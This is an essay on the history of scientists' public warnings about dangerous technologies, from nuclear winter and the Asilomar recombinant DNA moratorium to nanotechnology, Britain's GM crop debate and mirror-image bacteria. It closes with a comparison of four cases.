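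In 1961 the cardiologist Bernard Lown founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), which tested that assumption. Its members published a series of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1962, including an estimate of what a limited nuclear attack would do to greater Boston:

- One million of its three million people would die at once, and another million would die later from injuries and other effects.
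- Of the city's 6,560 doctors, 4,850 would die at once and only 640 would be unhurt.
- If those 640 worked 16 hours a day and spent 15 minutes on each patient, they would need about three weeks to see every casualty once.

Twelve years earlier, the same journal had published first-aid advice for an atomic attack. PSR considered the same medical problem and concluded that doctors should work to prevent nuclear war because they could not treat its victims. Any doctor could check the calculation and compare the result with an ordinary hospital's workload. As with the baby teeth, campaigners had presented the danger as a problem in the profession's own field.

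The articles show that some doctors were arguing very differently by 1962, but they don't show that PSR caused the change. Fear of fallout had already made many people doubt official reassurance. Interest among doctors fell after the test ban, as it did elsewhere.

The doctors' campaign revived around 1980, when Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Evgeny Chazov helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Chazov had treated Soviet leaders, so he could take their case to people Western campaigners could not easily reach. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

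The same access made Chazov a controversial partner. When the Soviet authorities were prosecuting members of an independent peace group, the Soviet dissident Sergei Batovrin wrote in the *New York Times* that dissidents deserved Chazov's prize. Because the doctors' movement needed official permission in Moscow, it could hardly defend people the government wanted to silence. Evangelista argues that the doctors still helped change Soviet policy, but other scientists were working alongside them, and from 1985 the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had his own reasons to end the arms race.

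### The nuclear winter warning

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that fires after a nuclear war could fill the sky with smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, known together as TTAPS, then used a computer model to estimate the effects. In their account, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cooling the land and causing crops to fail. Even a country that destroyed its enemy's weapons before the enemy could retaliate might suffer famine itself.

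Before publishing, the group sought scrutiny at a closed meeting in April 1983. Physical scientists examined the climate model, and biologists then considered what the cold and darkness would do to plants, animals and people. The biologists submitted their findings to the journal *Science* alongside the TTAPS paper.

Accounts differ on how far the reviewers agreed. The organisers kept reporters out of the meeting to prevent sensational or premature coverage, and Sagan later refused to release the transcript. One critic interviewed participants, most of whom did not describe a friendly reception or a consensus. A closed meeting lets scientists criticise a draft freely, but it can't reassure outsiders who don't know what the critics said.

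Sagan presented the theory to more than 10 million American homes on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He pointed out in *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, so the arsenals were far larger than deterrence required. He told a conference in Washington the next day that he wished the theory were "only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). *Science* published the papers on 23 December, after ABC had broadcast *The Day After*.

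In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan (1983) also called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size. He thanked several specialists for discussions or for reviewing a draft, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin and the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy.

### From winter to autumn

Scientists soon found weaknesses in the first model, which treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and left out winds and the oceans, which store heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that more realistic models gave a shorter and milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider considered the most apocalyptic conclusions very unlikely.

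The danger remained after the revision, since even modest cooling can ruin a harvest. Some criticisms also implied that the effects would be worse. For example, one researcher calculated that extra snow and ice would prolong the cooling. Toon and others later applied the theory to smaller conflicts, such as a war between India and Pakistan, and found that these too could harm agriculture worldwide.

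Congress heard Sagan's warning and also heard from Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb. The warning did not lead to the cuts Sagan wanted. In March 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but saw no need to change its policy. The journal *Nature* summed up this response as "so what?" in a headline.

The theory also attracted attention in the Soviet Union. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence. This is some evidence of Sagan's influence, but Gorbachev was negotiating with an American president and had good reason to praise an American scientist who wanted fewer weapons.

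### Whether Sagan should have gone public

Sagan's defenders can point to the urgency of the danger. Some officials in the Reagan administration thought a nuclear war could be won or at least survived, and a technical paper alone would have reached few voters. NTI's *When the People’s Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits the *Parade* article with changing the debate about whether anyone could win such a war. *Science* had already accepted the TTAPS paper, so Sagan was not using *Parade* to avoid review.

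Sagan's fame also protected his colleagues. Three of them worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared angering the administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections to the TTAPS paper. Sagan contributed to the paper mainly through this kind of help rather than through the science.

His critics objected to the publicity and its timing. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes an organised effort to attract reporters before the scientific papers appeared. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) traces some of the support to a group of foundations brought together by an official of the Rockefeller Family Fund. Foundation money doesn't make a climate model wrong, but the publicity campaign made it easier for opponents to treat the theory as propaganda.

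Sagan lost some credibility among scientists because of the publicity. According to Smithsonian magazine, some resented him for using his fame for advocacy, and he tended to emphasise the most extreme predictions. Because the public associated the theory with him, people's feelings about Sagan affected how they judged the work of all five scientists. Supporters of missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 and attacked him personally. They might have opposed the theory no matter how he announced it, but the milder results of 1986 made it easier to accuse him of exaggeration.

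Waiting eight weeks would have let other scientists read the evidence as soon as they heard the claim, probably without hurting the campaign much. It wouldn't have settled the argument about the model, which went on for years. While waiting, Sagan could have warned the public that even a limited nuclear war might disrupt the climate, and made clear which predictions described the worst case.

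## How warnings fared in genetics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Molecular biologists warned about their own experiments a decade before Sagan warned about weapons that other people controlled. Scientists still cite the biologists' warning as a model. Later warnings about nanotechnology, genetically modified crops and mirror-image bacteria had very different results.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

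In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg and urged him to stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first. He consulted other scientists and suspended the work before the end of winter. Mertz never went back to it, though by 1972 she had found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and might have become the first person to clone a gene if she had continued.

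Berg then organised a small conference on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. One participant, Francis Black of Yale, said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that those who died could easily be people who had no part in the research or its fame.

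That summer Herbert Boyer told another meeting that he and Stanley Cohen had joined genes from two bacterial plasmids (small rings of DNA) and made them work in *E. coli*. Scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers of recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). The academy put Berg in charge.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Watson, Boyer and Cohen, published their answer as a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

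- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other viruses

They asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

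### Why researchers complied

Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, or voluntary pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody surveyed them about their reasons, but several things probably helped. The request came from leaders of the field who were giving up experiments of their own. Their letter made clear which experiments to postpone, and researchers could carry on with most other work. The pause also looked short, since a conference was due within months. Finally, molecular biologists met often and depended heavily on NIH money, so anyone who defied the pause would have struggled to keep the work secret or to fund it.

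When the journal *Nature* reprinted the letter, it dropped a word, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson took the altered version to mean that his long-standing research was now forbidden. He immediately wrote to the journal to complain that the statement was pompous. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, instead stopped his own experiments of the first type and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo arguing for tighter limits.

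Money was not yet much of an obstacle, but it soon would be. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco then broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled commercial competition. A request that worked among academics in 1974 might have failed a few years later, when a company that delayed could have lost its lead.

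### The 1975 meeting

About 150 people, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its rules in 1976. Fredrickson describes an often bad-tempered meeting at which each group of specialists feared that strangers would restrict its work.

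Most of the participants knew how to move genes around, but few had worked on epidemics. When one panel proposed detailed safety rules for bacteria, Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemic disease. They admitted sheepishly that they probably had too little experience. The organisers acknowledged in a draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology. It took until 1977 for scientists at another conference to dismiss the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could easily become a dangerous germ.

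The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted one useful idea, "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped. This gave people who disagreed about the danger something to do about it, and some of them stayed up that night designing a safer virus.

Lawyers provided the other push towards agreement. Three days of talk about hypothetical germs had not united the scientists. On the third evening, a panel explained who might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, and one speaker suggested that the secretary of labour might set the rules. Fredrickson says the scientists then became more determined to agree among themselves.

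The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to the meeting the next morning. They proposed that research resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that some experiments remain off limits. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The NIH's new committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest physical safeguards, to P4, with the most. The NIH didn't substantially relax the guidelines until the end of 1978.

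### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They also didn't consider what would happen if someone released a modified organism on purpose, as farmers later did with crops. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely on their own, and asked for public participation. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

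Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes up his complaint and argues that the scientists reduced the subject to the risks they knew best, then expected everyone else to debate it on those terms.

Thirty years later, Berg (2004) defended the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He replied that gene therapy and genetically modified crops were still far off, whereas researchers were already planning experiments that might make someone ill. He also pointed out that more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, and said that scientists won the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves.

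The argument about the agenda is reasonable for a meeting of three and a half days, but it doesn't explain why the organisers had no plan to take up the wider questions elsewhere. The presence of journalists is a weaker defence, because all 16 had promised to publish nothing until the meeting was over. They could tell the public what scientists had decided, but they could not bring public objections into the discussion.

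Berg's claim about trust is only partly right, because the scientists' candour earned them praise but also caused alarm. A Cambridge resident who later helped write local rules told Cambridge Day that people took the pause as an admission of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not otherwise have accepted limits. About five years of hearings, draft laws and lawsuits followed. Berg said in a 1977 television interview, quoted by Distillations, that speaking out had been the right thing to do at the time, but that he didn't know whether he would do it again. Watson came to regret his support for the moratorium and campaigned against any law on the subject.

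Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The early fears now look excessive, but Fredrickson is right that nobody at Asilomar could have known that, so the precautions may still have been sensible.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, a local newspaper published their worries, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, called public hearings. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci changed the question from how to do the research safely, which scientists had asked at Asilomar, to why anyone should do it in one of the country's most crowded cities and what would go down the drains.

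On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he rejected the two obvious designs. If he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral people, the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any without a fixed opinion, since the dispute had begun among scientists.

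Sullivan instead chose residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, and a nun who worked for a hospital board. He also chose a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a field in which the panel at Asilomar had been weak.

The board met twice a week for four months and questioned scientists from both sides. Its members asked what precautions the city would need while the experts disagreed, rather than trying to settle which scientists were right about the danger. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions such as health monitoring and the use of weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside the laboratory. The council made these recommendations law and banned P4 work.

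George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson's only reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. Praise from both sides is good evidence that the process was fair, though it doesn't show that the rules were right. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city was forbidding work that the NIH allowed.

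The board declared the philosophical questions about genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge", so it left out much of what Asilomar had left out. It added a decision by people who would live near the laboratories and had no research grants to protect.

The rules did not drive biotechnology away. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, faced angry residents in Somerville and Boston, which had no rules, before it settled in Cambridge. The rules were not the only reason companies chose the city, since Biogen's scientists also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. But the rules settled a question that would otherwise have come up with every building permit.

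### Drexler's assemblers

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, took nanotechnology to the public before he had persuaded the experts. He published a short technical paper in 1981, but most people learned of his ideas from his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It describes "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything by putting atoms in chosen places. They might cure diseases and end scarcity, but they might also copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, a danger that became famous as "grey goo".

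The book popularized the word "nanotechnology". Kaiser (2006), in *Notes toward a Nanotech Timeline*, writes that many people thought Drexler had coined it, although a Japanese researcher had used it in the mid-1970s. Readers in computing and space circles were enthusiastic, and in 1992 Drexler explained his ideas to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore. That year he also published *Nanosystems*, a long technical book with the calculations that the popular one lacked. By then many chemists associated him with science fiction.

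Meanwhile, other scientists were using the word "nanotechnology" for work they could already do, such as making very small particles and imaging single atoms. They wanted public money for it, and *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007) describes a concerted effort in the 1990s to win a national programme. President Clinton announced one in January 2000. Three months later, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" cited Drexler's self-copying machines as a reason to give up some research altogether. Grey goo was now a political problem for scientists who were asking Congress for money.

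The chemist Richard Smalley was one of them. He had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, and he became Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler could not work. To control a chemical reaction, it would have to hold every nearby atom at once, and there wouldn't be room for that many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them in the right place.

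Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins without them, and that an artificial machine could bring molecules together in a similarly controlled way. Smalley answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 that the machines in cells work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He also accused Drexler of frightening children. The two men were partly arguing about different machines, since Smalley's objection about fingers didn't apply to Drexler's design. But Drexler had no experiment to show that his design would work.

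In the same week, President Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Drexler had helped make the field famous, and his supporters had hoped the law would include a study of molecular manufacturing. The final version instead included one on "molecular self-assembly", which is closer to ordinary chemistry.

Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examines attempts to build young fields of research or advocacy. It discusses molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, under the heading of failure modes, though Muehlhauser studied these two cases less thoroughly than some others. Convincing chemists before writing for the public might have spared Drexler some hostility, but it would not have produced a working assembler. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise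 Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, were worried about experiments they could do within weeks.

### "GM Nation?"

Scientists have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, and that more facts will win them over. Researchers who study public attitudes to science call this the deficit model. Britain's debate over genetically modified (GM) crops is one of the best-known counterexamples.

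By the late 1990s British shoppers had good reason to doubt officials who said food was safe. Ministers had insisted that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. When companies wanted to grow GM crops commercially, the government commissioned a review of the science and a study of the economics, and paid for a public debate called "GM Nation?". In the summer of 2003 people held more than 600 local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires.

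Most respondents were uneasy about GM crops, and more than half never wanted them grown in Britain. Critics replied that the participants had selected themselves, and campaign groups had encouraged supporters to attend. The questionnaires had clearly exaggerated the opposition. When academics who evaluated the debate surveyed a representative sample of the public, just over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and many of the rest took neither side.

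The organisers had foreseen this objection. They also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue, who met in small groups and then had two weeks to find out more before meeting again. They became more willing to accept that GM crops might help medicine or poor countries, but also more worried about the risks and more doubtful about the companies and the government. The deficit model predicts that worry and doubt would fall as people learned more. The sample was small, though, and some participants may have done their reading on campaigners' websites.

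Many of the public's questions about GM crops went beyond biology. People wanted to know who would profit, whether farmers would depend on a few companies, and whether anyone could undo the change if it went wrong. A toxicologist can show that a variety of maize is safe to eat without answering any of these questions. Issues in Science and Technology describes the worldwide conflict over GM crops as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded. That is a fair description of what people argued about, but a broader meeting in 1975 would not necessarily have prevented the conflict. Much of Britain's mistrust, for example, came from the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis.

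In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions. Its maker withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody had made one, but some synthetic biologists, who try to build living systems from parts, hoped to make one to study how life works.

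Living things recognise one another partly by molecular shape, so immune systems might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food to grow, it might spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Synthetic biologists could say how close anyone was to building such a cell, but they needed immunologists to say whether a body could fight it and ecologists to say whether it could survive in soil or the sea. The researchers who were worried consulted these specialists before going public, and some of them became co-authors. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages.

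One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Like Berg, she was arguing against her own research, so it was hard to accuse her of ignorance or of envying a rival. The group asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria were safe. They did not object to research on single mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Anyone who doubted the warning could read the technical report the day the warning came out, whereas Sagan's magazine article on nuclear winter had appeared before the scientific papers.

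Scientists held further meetings in 2025, including conferences in Paris and Manchester. Few people defended making a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would be valuable for producing drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Sceptics thought such a cell was so far off that restrictions would mostly harm useful chemistry. The warning has met little resistance so far because hardly anyone makes a living from mirror bacteria. Limiting mirror ribosomes would be harder, since some laboratories want them.

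### The four cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Molecular nanotechnology | GM crops in Britain | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Leaders of the field, some of them doing the experiments | An engineer whom many chemists did not accept as an expert | Campaigners and some scientists | Specialists from several fields, including some who had worked towards the technology |
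| Order of outreach | Fellow scientists first, the public later | A popular book before the detailed technical case | Public debate after companies had crops to sell | Experts in other fields first, then the public |
| Request | Precise: postpone two types of experiment until a conference | Broad: prepare for assemblers | Varied, up to a complete ban | Precise: do not make mirror bacteria |
| Commercial stakes | Small in 1974, then growing fast | Large research budgets | High | Low for the bacteria, higher for mirror molecules |
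| Outcome | Researchers complied, and the NIH issued rules | Funding grew without Drexler | The maker withdrew the one approved crop | Limits still under discussion in 2025 |

The two warnings that researchers took most seriously came from inside the field and included a precise request. But in both cases, little money was at stake when the warning came, and the scientists who gave it could stop the work themselves. We can't tell from four cases which of these features mattered, because no two cases differed in only one of them. Drexler, for example, differed from Berg in his standing, his audience and his request, and he was also warning about something that might be impossible.

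The outcomes aren't comparable either. Berg wanted a pause and got one, whereas the British debate had no single aim to judge it by. These cases are also famous, and warnings that experts quietly ignored probably wouldn't be. To find out whether it helps to approach experts first, a historian would need a long list of warnings, including forgotten ones, chosen without knowing how each ended.
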